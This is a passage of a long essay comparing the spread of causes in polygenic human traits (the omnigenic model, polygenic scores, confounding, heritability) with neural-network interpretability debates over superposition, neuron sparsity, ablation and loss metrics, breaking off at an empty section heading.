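Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) turned the idea into equations in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*. As *Twelve years of GWAS discoveries for osteoporosis and related traits* summarises their definitions, a core gene is one whose product affects the trait without going through the regulation of another gene, and the trait changes in proportion to each core gene's activity. The genetic variance of the trait is then

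V = Σ γⱼ² Var(xⱼ) + Σ γⱼγₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)

where xⱼ is the genetic part of core gene j's activity, γⱼ is its effect on the trait, and the second sum covers every pair of different core genes. Variants near a gene usually change only that gene, so they add to the first sum. Distant variants, which act through the network, can change many core genes at once and so add to both.

The second sum can dominate V because it has far more terms. Suppose there are 100 core genes, each with an effect of 1 and a variance of 1, and nearby variants supply 30% of that variance and distant ones 70%. If the genes vary independently, V is 100 and the distant variants hold 70% of it. If the distant variants also give every pair of core genes a covariance of 0.1, the 9,900 ordered pairs raise V to 1,090. Nearby variants still supply 30, so the distant variants now hold 97%. This amplification occurs only if the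 network shifts core genes in directions that reinforce each other's effects on the trait. If the effects cancel out, it disappears.

A competing explanation is that a disease looks polygenic because it combines several simpler processes. Diabetes, for instance, depends on blood fats, body fat and the cells that make insulin, which surely explains some of its polygenicity. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (2021) tested this explanation on traits much closer to the chemistry, such as blood urate levels, and found that these can be hugely polygenic too. Splitting a disease into its component processes therefore leaves most of the polygenicity unexplained.

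Ružičková, Hledík and Tkačik (2024) tested the network idea more directly in *Quantitative omnigenic model discovers interpretable genome-wide associations*. They predicted the activity of each gene in yeast, whose regulatory network biologists have partly mapped. Their model allowed a variant's effect to travel only along known connections, and it predicted about as well as a conventional GWAS model with hundreds of times as many parameters. A network can thus compress a long list of effects, at least for gene activity in yeast, where a map of the network already exists, but the map for human diseases is much less complete.

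Critics of the model mostly accept that the causes are widely spread but object to the idea of core genes. Naomi Wray and colleagues argued in 2018 that core genes are an unwarranted assumption, and that researchers should use the data on each trait to decide whether it has them. In Quanta Magazine's *Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait*, Wray grants that some conditions have a core. Huntington's disease comes from a defect in one gene, while variants elsewhere seem to influence when symptoms begin and how bad they get. But she thinks most common diseases may come from disturbances in countless places acting together, without all passing through a small set of genes. David Goldstein, another geneticist quoted in the article, also doubts that diseases must run through core genes.

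Boyle and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that some diseases have no core genes, and they suggested a test. If a disease does have core genes, knowing the DNA and activity of all of them should make information about the peripheral genes useless for predicting it. Nobody can yet run this test on a whole human disease, and for now the evidence for many small causes is much stronger than the evidence that they converge on a few genes. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* (2025) still describes most genetic associations as hard to link to a trait by a mechanism, although individual core genes have explained a good deal in particular diseases.

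### How well addition fits

Shares are easiest to interpret when effects add up, and in human genetics this assumption works surprisingly well. *Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits based on fifty years of twin studies* (Polderman et al., 2015) compared identical twins, who share all their variants, with fraternal twins, who share half on average. If effects add up and the twins' shared home makes no difference, identical twins should correlate twice as strongly as fraternal twins. The data were consistent with this for 69% of traits. The test is not strict, because a shared home raises the fraternal correlation relative to the identical one, interactions among variants lower it, and the two effects can cancel.

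A good fit also reveals less about mechanism than one might expect. Suppose a trait appears only in people who carry both of two variants. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a person either has a variant or doesn't, and that the two occur independently. If 90% of people carry each variant, an additive model explains 95% of the trait's variance. At 50% it explains 67%, and at 10% only 18%, although the mechanism is pure interaction in every case. The additive model fits well when the variants are common because most people already carry the other variant, so gaining one usually produces the trait. The fit is therefore "local" in Lewontin's sense, because it depends on how common the variants are in the population studied.

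### Systems with a few large causes

It is tempting to explain other difficult subjects by thousands of small causes that roughly add up. In Slate Star Codex's *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander suggests that sciences make slow progress when their subjects are "massively polycausal". Genetics was stuck while researchers looked for a single gene for each trait, and recovered once they measured everything and added up the effects. Psychiatrists who link depression to a lack of zinc may be like geneticists who found one gene for intelligence, in that the link may be real but explains little of the variation. Alexander imagines scientists publishing ever better predictive scores, and showing that lead causes crime by showing that a score improves when lead is added to it.

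Alexander doubts that anyone could build such a score for depression, because DNA letters take one of four values and stay fixed for life, whereas zinc levels, childhood and brain chemistry all influence each other. He also says multiple sclerosis might account for less than 1% of the variation in depression across a population but nearly all of the depression in a few patients. An N calculated from population variance would mislead a doctor about those patients.

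This last caveat points to a more general reply, that in many systems a few causes dwarf the rest. For example, suppose a computer program has 1,000 steps, of which 999 take a millisecond each and one compares every record in a list of 10,000 with every other. At a microsecond per comparison, that one step takes about 100 seconds, while the other 999 take about one second in total. N for the running time is about 1.02. A programmer who treated the slowness as massively polycausal and tuned all 1,000 steps equally would waste nearly all the effort.

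The difference comes from how causes combine. Height is a sum of many small contributions, and addition tends to keep N high. The program multiplies the effect of one step by 100 million, and multiplication tends to make a few causes much larger than the rest. A neural network does a great deal of adding and multiplying, so we cannot infer from genetics which pattern it will follow.

### Neurons with several jobs

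Researchers who looked for the causes of a network's competence one neuron at a time ran into polysemantic neurons, which respond to things that seem unrelated. The best-known one, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) wrote that neurons in large language models rarely seem to match clean features.

Their explanation was superposition. Two neurons give a two-dimensional space, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three features placed at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first feature is present, reading along its direction gives 1, and reading along the other two gives −0.5 each. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero removes the false readings, so the two neurons have stored three features without error. If two features are present together,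 each reading is 0.5 instead of 1, so superposition works best when features are rare enough that they seldom coincide. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover them. The networks kept only the most important features when features were usually present, but stored them in overlapping directions when they were rare. More dimensions give much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows very quickly.

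If real networks do this on a large scale, looking at single neurons is a poor way to find causes, which is why researchers built sparse autoencoders. But polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways they can arise. In the simplest, a network has two neurons and two features, but the feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the features themselves don't overlap.

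### The challenge from Goodfire

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to find the original examples of polysemantic neurons, argued that researchers had misread the evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the improved version, by his count, 99% to 100% were. He varied the size of the network by a factor of 300 and found that small versions had broader categories rather than mixtures of unrelated things. For example, a small network had one neuron for many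 kinds of car, which split into specific cars as the network grew.

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Neurons in recent models can output large negative numbers as well as positive ones, and he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. An OpenAI project that he started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

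The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the sequence "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", in which "iy" never appears. He treats this as one job that developed offshoots, but another researcher might count two. He says that the figure changes with the threshold for ignoring weak activations and with the definition of "one thing", and that nobody should rely on it too heavily. It comes from an informal essay, and it would be much more convincing if people who had not seen the essay sorted the neurons and reached a similar figure.

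*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with more formal tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. The researchers kept the strongest activations on each pass and zeroed the weakest 92.2%. The model's loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the actual next token, rose by only 2.9%.

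The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the judge used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token, and this repaired 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. That figure covers only strong activations. If an ablation did 10 units of damage and at most 8 were restorable, for example, a score of 73% would mean about 5.8 units repaired.

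### What the critics replied

The essay spread widely, but several prominent researchers were unimpressed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the essay too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

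Others found that much of the claim held up. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, which include the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it contributes the name "John" in both cases.

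Superposition might also remain elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, where layers have to pass a lot of information through limited space, but not in the neurons, where overlap would create too much noise. Other researchers still treat neurons as polysemantic, including Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They add that even with perfect features, the narrow residual stream would create connections between unrelated features, which a researcher reading the weights could mistake for part of the mechanism.

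The most useful reply for measuring spread is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which repeats the ablation test on 23 open models. It points out that Goodfire had left one expert untouched, a shared one that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together instead of layer by layer, keeping 12% of them was enough to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

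They then asked how many neurons each model needs to stay within the same limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Three other families showed the same pattern, with the number needed growing by a factor of 1.4 to 6. A larger model can thus be sparser in percentage terms even though each of its predictions depends on more neurons.

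The two Goodfire results don't answer the question of spread. Spread is about how many neurons each job needs, while Cammarata's 90% is about how many jobs each neuron has. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had one job that fitted in a sentence, a full account of one predicted token could run to 286,000 sentences, more than Boyle and colleagues' estimate of the number of causes of height. Many of those neurons presumably contribute very little, so N might be far lower, but neither group has published the shares needed to calculate it.

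### What a small rise in loss can hide

Loss is an average over tokens, most of which are ordinary. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, measured in natural logarithms, so a rise of 2.9% is 0.058. If ablation ruins an ability that matters for one token in 1,000, and the probability of the right token there falls from 50% to 0.3%, the loss on that token rises by about 5 and the average rises by about 0.005. A rise of 0.058 could therefore include eleven such failures, and the average would not show whether one of the ruined abilities was refusing dangerous requests.

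In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) argues that a sparse autoencoder that captured just 10% of a model's features might still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Bushnaq expects the problem to get worse as models improve, because a small part of a very capable model may be enough to predict common tokens roughly right. The same rise in loss would then mean that far more of the internal structure was missing.

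Percentages of "loss recovered" can overstate how good a reconstruction is. Suppose a model's loss is 2, and it rises to 10 when researchers zero a layer but only to 2.5 when they replace the layer with their reconstruction of it. The reconstruction recovers 7.5 of the 8 units of loss that zeroing added, or 94%. But the final loss is still 25% higher than the original, and the 94% mostly reflects how badly zeroing damaged the model. In a reply to Bushnaq, Leo Gao warned that comparisons with zeroing give misleadingly large numbers.

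The choice of test prompts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises both Goodfire studies but notes that people originally wanted to interpret transformers to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody expected. Ordinary text contains little such behaviour, so researchers with this goal should run the ablation on the rare prompts they care about and report the result separately.

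### Networks have no agreed units

N depends on what we count. Suppose a network represents "this request is harmful" as a direction spread evenly over 1,000 neurons. In the same network, N for this feature is 1,000 if we count neurons and 1 if we count directions.

Geneticists have a milder version of this problem. Height has 12,111 causes if they count the independent SNPs found by Yengo and colleagues, and 7,209 if they count segments. But geneticists agree on what a DNA letter is, whereas interpretability researchers disagree about the basic unit of a network. The evidence differs from one network to another. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that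 for AlexNet, an older image classifier, explanations in terms of neurons were less complete and harder to interpret than explanations in terms of the directions along which the activations vary most.

Size complicates the comparison further. As a network grows, one car neuron may split into 20 neurons for particular models of car, as in Cammarata's retrained classifiers. A count of neurons may then go up even though the network still recognises cars in much the same way. This could explain some of the increase in the Gemma 3 family.

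The units also don't reliably add up. Researchers often assume that they can scale the directions for different features and add them together. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed one steering vector that produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered a model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary features combine this unpredictably, and he grants that adding directions often works well. But they do show that we can't assume shares measured separately will still hold when several parts change at once.

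### When other parts compensate

Ablation means removing a part to see how much of the effect disappears, which measures the part's share if parts contribute independently. But if either of two parts can supply the right answer alone, removing just one changes nothing, so both get a share of zero even though removing both destroys the behaviour. If both parts are necessary, removing either one destroys the behaviour, so each gets a share of 100% and the shares add up to 200%.

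Language models contain a more active kind of redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports that when one attention layer was ablated, a later layer often increased its own contribution and made up part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches parts off at random during training and might have taught them to cope with damage. A researcher who ablates parts one by one will therefore underestimate how much many of them contribute.

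It helps to remove parts in groups, as Tigges and colleagues did when they zeroed thousands of activations together. A more systematic remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the difference a part makes over every order in which researchers could add the parts back. In both of the two-part cases above, it gives each part a share of one half, so the shares add up to 100% and N is 2. With many parts there are far too many orders to try, so researchers have to sample them. The Shapley value also doesn't distinguish parts that can replace each other from parts that must work together, and someone planning to disable a behaviour needs to know the difference.

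Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. In normal use, the model may rely on all those neurons for the fact, or it may rely on a few, with the others compensating only after those few are ablated. Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring what the surviving neurons contribute before and after each ablation. If the contributions stay the same, the fact was already spread across the neurons, and if they rise sharply, part of the apparent spread comes from the ablation.

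## Whether predicting a trait from DNA counts as understanding it

Geneticists can add up thousands of small genetic effects to predict a trait long before they can explain any of those effects. Plomin and von Stumm (2021), in *Polygenic scores*, defend such prediction as a worthwhile goal in itself. Their critics reply that a score can predict well for reasons that have little to do with biology. Much of the dispute is about how people describe the scores.

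### The case for prediction

The psychologists Plomin and von Stumm treat prediction and explanation as separate goals. Someone who wants to predict a trait tries to account for as much of its variance as possible, by whatever means, while someone who wants to explain it tries to work out what causes what, and may accept an answer that accounts for very little variance. They object to saying that a score "explains" variance, and prefer "predicts", because a score doesn't show how differences in DNA become associated with behaviour. They claim that a score is valuable without claiming that it amounts to understanding.

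One practical reason is that a person's inherited DNA stays the same for life, so a score calculated at birth predicts an adult trait as well as one calculated at forty. Doctors or teachers could use it to find people at risk before anything goes wrong. The geneticist Sasha Gusev harshly criticizes some scores, but he gives examples that support this argument in *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*. A model of prostate cancer based on age and family history ranks a random patient above a random healthy man 78% of the time, and adding a polygenic score raises this to 84%. For breast cancer, a score raises the figure from 56% to 65%. A clinic could use these scores to decide whom to screen more often without knowing what any of the SNPs does.

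Plomin and von Stumm's other reason is that GWAS succeeded where candidate-gene studies had failed. They call prediction "the necessary first step towards explanation". "Necessary" seems too strong, since researchers found the genes for cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease through linkage analysis, without any polygenic score. Biologists also use the GWAS, not the score, to decide where in the genome to look, because the score adds up the results and discards their locations.

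### How much a score tells us about one person

In 2021, Plomin and von Stumm reported that the best polygenic scores predicted 2% of the variance in liability to major depression, 7% in intelligence, 11% in years of schooling and 15% in school test results at age 16. In January 2026, *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (Lin, 2026) put the best figure for cognitive and educational outcomes at 18%. These numbers are small, as are those for most predictors in the behavioural sciences. Official inspectors' ratings of English schools, which parents use to choose schools, predict only 4% of the variance in the same test results.

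The share of variance a DNA score predicts is the square of its correlation with the trait, so a score that predicts 10% of the variance has a correlation of √0.10 ≈ 0.32. Plomin and von Stumm admit that such a score predicts any one person's trait only loosely, but say it separates people at the extremes quite well. The tenth of people with the lowest DNA scores for IQ have an average IQ of 92, and the tenth with the highest have an average of 108. For the schooling score, 25% of the lowest tenth and 75% of the highest tenth go to university. For the schizophrenia score, the odds of a diagnosis are 4.6 times as high in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth.

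Despite these contrasts, polygenic scores leave a great deal of uncertainty about individuals. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points overall and would still be 15 × √0.9 ≈ 14.2 points among people with the same polygenic score, so knowing someone's score narrows the range of likely IQs by about 5%. If both the score and IQ follow bell curves, about 28% of people in the top tenth of scores have a below-average IQ. The odds ratio for schizophrenia also looks less dramatic when converted to probabilities. If 0.5% of the bottom tenth developed the condition, about 2.3% of the top tenth would.

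Gusev thinks the prospects for predicting IQ are worse than this suggests. In one large British study, a genetic score built directly from IQ tests explained only 2.9% of the variance in IQ. A score for schooling, built from data on about 3 million people, explained about 6%. Even a perfect score made from common variants would explain only about 19%. A person one standard deviation above average on that perfect score would be expected to have an IQ 6.5 points above average. By comparison, when the same person takes two IQ tests a month apart, the results differ by about 8 points on average.

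*Why I am not a polygenic score nihilist*, a reply to sceptics such as Gusev, accepts that the scores account for little of the variance but questions whether that matters. Suppose people with very low scores leave school at 16 on average and people with very high scores at 20. If luck also strongly affects when people leave, the score will account for little of the variance, but the four-year difference in averages will remain. This is a good argument for using scores in research on large groups, but it doesn't help a parent who wants to know about one child.

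### The chopsticks score

Critics often call polygenic scores confounded. A confounder is something that is related to both the predictor and the outcome, and so makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Plomin and von Stumm discuss three things that critics have in mind:

- Assortative mating, in which people have children with partners who resemble them. If well-educated people marry each other, variants linked to education end up together in their children.
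- Gene–environment correlation. Parents with high scores for education pass on their DNA, but they also tend to pay for tutors and expect their children to study.
- Population stratification, in which a sample contains groups that differ in ancestry and also differ in the trait, possibly for unrelated reasons.

In their view, calling a score confounded because of these things "confuses explanation and prediction". All three help predict who will do well at school in the population where they occur, and removing them would make the predictions worse. They become a problem only when someone draws a causal conclusion.

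The hardest case for this view is a study of who uses chopsticks. Any SNP that is more common in people of Asian ancestry will help predict chopstick use, although the explanation is culture. In an invented sample of 2,000 people, half have East Asian ancestry. Of that half, 90% use chopsticks, compared with 10% of the rest. 80% of the first group and 20% of the second also carry a certain letter of DNA that has no effect on anything.

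| | Chopstick users among carriers | Chopstick users among non-carriers |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian ancestry | 720 of 800 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Other ancestry | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Everyone | 740 of 1,000 (74%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |

In the whole sample, this useless letter accounts for 23% of the variance in chopstick use. A score that combined hundreds of such letters would identify each person's ancestry almost perfectly and account for about 64% of the variance, far more than any real score for behaviour. It would also work on new people drawn from the same population. But editing the letters would not change whether anyone uses chopsticks, and the score would be wrong about a child of Korean ancestry whose adoptive family eats with forks.

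Plomin and von Stumm accept this score as a legitimate predictor. They argue that once researchers have chosen a trait and a population, any inherited difference that predicts the trait may count, whether it does so through ancestry, geography or culture. Their position is consistent, and a restaurant could use the score to decide how many pairs of chopsticks to buy. In practice, geneticists adjust a GWAS for the main patterns of genetic similarity in the sample, which removes much of the effect of ancestry. Plomin and von Stumm ask where such corrections should stop, since all genetic variance is ancestral in the end. There may be no good answer for prediction, but when the aim is to find causes, the natural place to stop is a comparison between siblings, whose DNA differs by a chance draw from the same two parents.

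Plomin and von Stumm say that when a score correlates with a trait, causation can run only one way, because no behaviour can change the DNA a person inherited. The chopsticks example also shows that this rules out reverse causation but not confounding. Chopstick use and DNA correlate because families pass on both DNA and customs, even though neither causes the other.

Predicting a trait is not enough for understanding it, since the chopsticks score predicts chopstick use without helping us understand why people use chopsticks. Plomin and von Stumm would agree, because they name culture as the explanation. But the example undermines some of their language. In the same paper, they say that scores let researchers directly assess people's "genetic propensities", yet a person with a high chopsticks score has no genetic propensity to use chopsticks. Their arguments support treating a score as a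 forecast, but not as a measurement of something in the person.

The mistake has serious consequences when people compare groups. The Behavior Genetics Association's *BGA Statement Against the Misuse of Behavioral Genetics Research* (2025) warns that scores may differ between groups because of statistical artefacts or different environments rather than genetic differences. Kleman, Lin and colleagues urge similar caution in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* (2026).

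### Scores as predispositions

In *Challenging the utility of polygenic scores for social science* (2023), the criminologist Callie Burt disputes that a score measures a propensity. She argues that scores for social outcomes such as schooling include environmental effects that appear to be genetic. Some of these effects come from stratification and some from families. A third source, which she calls downward causation, arises when society treats people differently because of an inherited characteristic, as it would if schools turned away children with red hair. Burt thinks that confounding is inevitable for such outcomes and that better statistics won't remove it.

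Some of the best evidence for Burt's view comes from studies that Gusev cites. In one, a score predicted 12% of the variance in schooling, but only 5% after researchers adjusted for the parents' education, which alone predicted more than 20%. This drop probably exaggerates the problem, because parents' education partly reflects genes they passed on, so adjusting for it also removes some real genetic influence. Comparisons within families avoid this difficulty. They suggest that the direct effects of common variants on the people who carry them account for 4% of the variance in schooling, out of 13% associated with those variants in total. For IQ, the figures are 14% out of 24%. Burt's argument is therefore strong for schooling and weaker for IQ. Gusev says that this kind of confounding seems negligible for most traits.

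Burt also objects that the biology behind scores is partial and mostly unknown. Scores use common SNPs and leave out many rarer variants and larger rearrangements of DNA, which are individually more likely to affect how genes work. Wainschtein and colleagues have since weakened the claim that the biology is partial, finding that common variants account for about 68% of the heritability estimated from relatives and rare ones for only 20%. But these percentages don't show what the variants do, so the claim that the biology is mostly unknown still holds.

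In a 2026 commentary titled "Polygenic Risk Scores Are Not Genetic Predispositions", the behavioural scientist Remy Furrer and the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer object to calling these scores predispositions. A score is an estimate from a statistical model of a population, and the biological mechanisms behind it are unclear. NEPC's *Code Acts in Education* quotes their argument that a score "is not an internal predisposition waiting to be realized". The NEPC article specifically criticises a British study that used scores to identify poor children with high academic potential and described a score as an estimate of a person's genetic predisposition. A teacher who read that phrase might well conclude that a child with a low score lacked some inner capacity.

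In a blog post, Turkheimer went further and wrote that "A PGS measures nothing", which is an exaggeration. A height score reflects variants that make people taller, along with SNPs that merely lie near them, and it works almost as well after researchers adjust for geography. The warning in the title is still sound, because nobody can tell from a score alone how much of it is like the height case and how much is like the chopsticks case.

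Scores for education also face a problem by Plomin and von Stumm's own standard, because a prediction is useful only if it adds to what people already know. According to Gusev, much of the information a score gives about a pupil's later results is already available from the parents' education, and most of what the score adds beyond that disappears once the school has the pupil's first grades. Plomin and von Stumm could answer that a newborn has no grades, but the consortium behind the largest genetic study of schooling tells people who receive individual results to regard them "essentially as entertainment".

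### Where accuracy drops

Researchers usually test a polygenic score on people much like those whose data were used to set its weights. Geneticists have found for many traits that accuracy often falls sharply in people who are less similar. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* (Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues, 2020) and *The polygenic score paradox* (PHG Foundation) give several examples, and Gusev adds a comparison across four countries.

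| Trait | Variance predicted in people like the original sample | Variance predicted in others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 11% (UK) | 3% (Japan) | Mostafavi and colleagues |
| Years of schooling | 10.6% (European-Americans) | 1.6% (African-Americans) | Mostafavi and colleagues |
| Body mass index | 17.6% (Europeans) | 2.2% (rural Ugandans) | PHG Foundation |
| IQ | 2.6% (UK) | 0.6% (Poland), 0.5% (China), 0.6% (Nigeria) | Gusev |

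Linkage disequilibrium is one cause of the drop. Suppose a SNP in the score does nothing itself but has a correlation of 0.9 with a nearby variant that affects height. It then captures 0.9² = 81% of that variant's contribution. In a population with a different history, the correlation might be 0.3, and the SNP would capture only 9%, even though the variant has the same effect on the body. Variants also differ in frequency between populations. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* (Ding, Hou and colleagues, 2023) showed that accuracy declines gradually as people become genetically more distant from the original sample, rather than in steps at the borders between groups.

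Researchers can repair much of this kind of damage with better data. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists build a more accurate Alzheimer's risk score using global DNA data*, reports that a score built from European data predicted nothing in people of African ancestry, while one that pooled data from several populations closed most of the gap. Pooling has also improved prediction of educational attainment. In *Shared genetic architectures of educational attainment in East Asian and European populations*, a pooled score explained up to 4.0% of the variance in East Asian samples and 6.1% in a European one.

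Differences in DNA are unlikely to fully explain the loss of accuracy. Poles are genetically close to the British, yet the IQ score lost more than three quarters of its accuracy in Poland. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that culture can mask, unmask or even reverse a genetic effect. For instance, a variant that makes teeth prone to decay will matter less in a town that adds fluoride to its water.

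Mostafavi and colleagues tested how much such circumstances matter by holding ancestry nearly constant. They took 337,536 unrelated people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, who all described themselves as white British and were genetically similar in ancestry. They built scores from some of these people and compared the scores' accuracy in subgroups of the rest. A score for diastolic blood pressure was about 1.15 times as accurate in women as in men, and 1.35 times as accurate when the weights came only from women. A score for body mass index was 1.4 times as accurate in the youngest quarter of the sample as in the oldest. The largest difference was for years of schooling, where the score was twice as accurate in the most deprived quarter as in the least deprived. This is about as large as the average difference in accuracy between Europeans and East Asians.

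Mostafavi and colleagues' results fit better with the same variants having larger effects in some groups than with some groups having more varied environments. A more varied environment leaves genes a smaller share of the variance. If genetic variance is 30 units out of 100, heritability is 30%, and if a more varied environment raises the total to 150, heritability falls to 20%. But the study found that heritability stayed the same or rose as the total variance increased, so varied environments can't be the main reason for the differences between groups. The same variants also seem to matter in each group, since the genetic correlations between groups were close to 1.

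The schooling result should be read with some caution because adults' wealth depends partly on their education. Dividing people by wealth therefore also groups them by schooling, which leaves less variation to predict within each group. Mostafavi and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to know the causes of any of the three differences.

That uncertainty is a good reason to deny that the score provides much understanding. People who understood how variants affect schooling could predict where the score would fail, just as someone who understands why water boils can predict that it will boil at a lower temperature on a mountain. Researchers mostly find out where the score fails by testing it on new people.

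### What whole genomes have added

Polygenic scores predict less variance than heritability estimates suggest they could, and for years geneticists disagreed about whether the estimates were too high or the studies were missing variants. Whole-genome data have narrowed the disagreement. Wainschtein and colleagues estimated heritability for 34 traits and found an average of 28%, with 71% for height and 34% for body mass index. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, from February 2026, gives similar figures of 74% and 31%. This agreement gives some confidence in the methods, but both studies rely on UK Biobank, so they are not independent evidence about people elsewhere.

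*The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* observes that both camps think these results settle the debate but disagree about who won. The two camps are partly using different benchmarks. Wainschtein and colleagues judged their results against estimates from relatives in the same sample. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, Gusev compares the results with twin studies, which usually estimate heritability at 50% to 60% for common traits. He notes that two other methods, both based on variation within families, also give an average of about 30%, and concludes that twin estimates are roughly twice the true figure. The three studies covered different traits, so the average is better evidence of a general problem with twin studies than of the heritability of any one trait.

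In the same data, correcting for ancestry and birthplace lowered the heritability estimates for education and an IQ test but barely changed the estimate for height. Before any adjustment, Wainschtein and colleagues' method gave heritabilities of 48% to 61% for education and the IQ test. Adjusting for genetic ancestry lowered them to 40–43%, and adjusting for birthplace in increasingly fine detail lowered them to about 33%. A good part of the original estimate for education therefore came from people with similar DNA living in similar places, which is the chopsticks problem within a single country. Nobody knows whether the final adjustment removed too little or too much.

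Scores could still improve a lot. On average, the common variants that Wainschtein and colleagues could individually link to a trait accounted for 31% of the heritability due to common variants, and the rare variants they could link accounted for 11% of the heritability due to rare variants.

### What a successful score establishes

Purcell and colleagues inferred that schizophrenia has very many causes because their score improved as they added SNPs with weaker associations. That improvement alone isn't conclusive. A score for chopstick use would improve in the same way, because thousands of SNPs differ slightly in frequency between populations and each helps a little to identify a person's ancestry. Researchers therefore have to show that the pattern remains after correcting for ancestry and geography. For height it clearly does, and the conclusion that thousands of variants each have a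 tiny effect is secure. Schooling surely has many small genetic effects too, but some of the apparent ones are due to stratification.

Predictive success also supports the view that genetic effects roughly add up. In Gusev's account of the whole-genome study, a model that adds the effects of variants fitted most of the traits very well. For diseases, according to *Polygenic backgrounds influence phenotypic consequences of variants in cells, individuals, and populations*, each risk variant adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, and so multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. A variant that doubles the odds raises a 1% risk to about 2%, but raises a 20% risk to about 33%. Whether the variant's effect depends on a person's other genes is therefore partly a matter of whether we measure the effect in log odds or in risk.

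Some traits may be exceptions. *Heritability*, an essay on disputes in the field, argues that non-additive effects are important and widely misunderstood. Body mass index is a plausible exception, because heritability estimates from siblings range from 39% to 55%, while two methods that exclude most interactions give 29% to 34%.

*From GWAS Signals to Molecular Mechanisms* points out that a high risk score doesn't show whether the risk comes from fat storage, insulin release, inflammation or something else. This matters most to someone who wants to treat the disease, because two people with the same high score for diabetes could be at risk for different reasons and might need different drugs. Researchers could tell these two people apart by calculating a separate score for each biological process, but first they have to find out which variants affect which process.

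## Whether predicting a model's behaviour counts as understanding it

Predicting a model's behaviour is not enough to understand it, because anyone with a copy of a neural network can predict what it will do almost perfectly by running it, without knowing how it works. Given the same weights, input and random choices of token, the copy will produce the same answer, apart from rare differences due to rounding. Geneticists have no comparable predictor for people.

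Interpretability research that aims at prediction therefore needs a harder target. Researchers could try to predict a model's behaviour on new kinds of input, with much less computation than running the model, or from its internals before it acts. Their predictions should also be better than what a careful observer could guess from inputs and outputs alone, because otherwise the work on internals has added nothing.

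### What testing can't rule out

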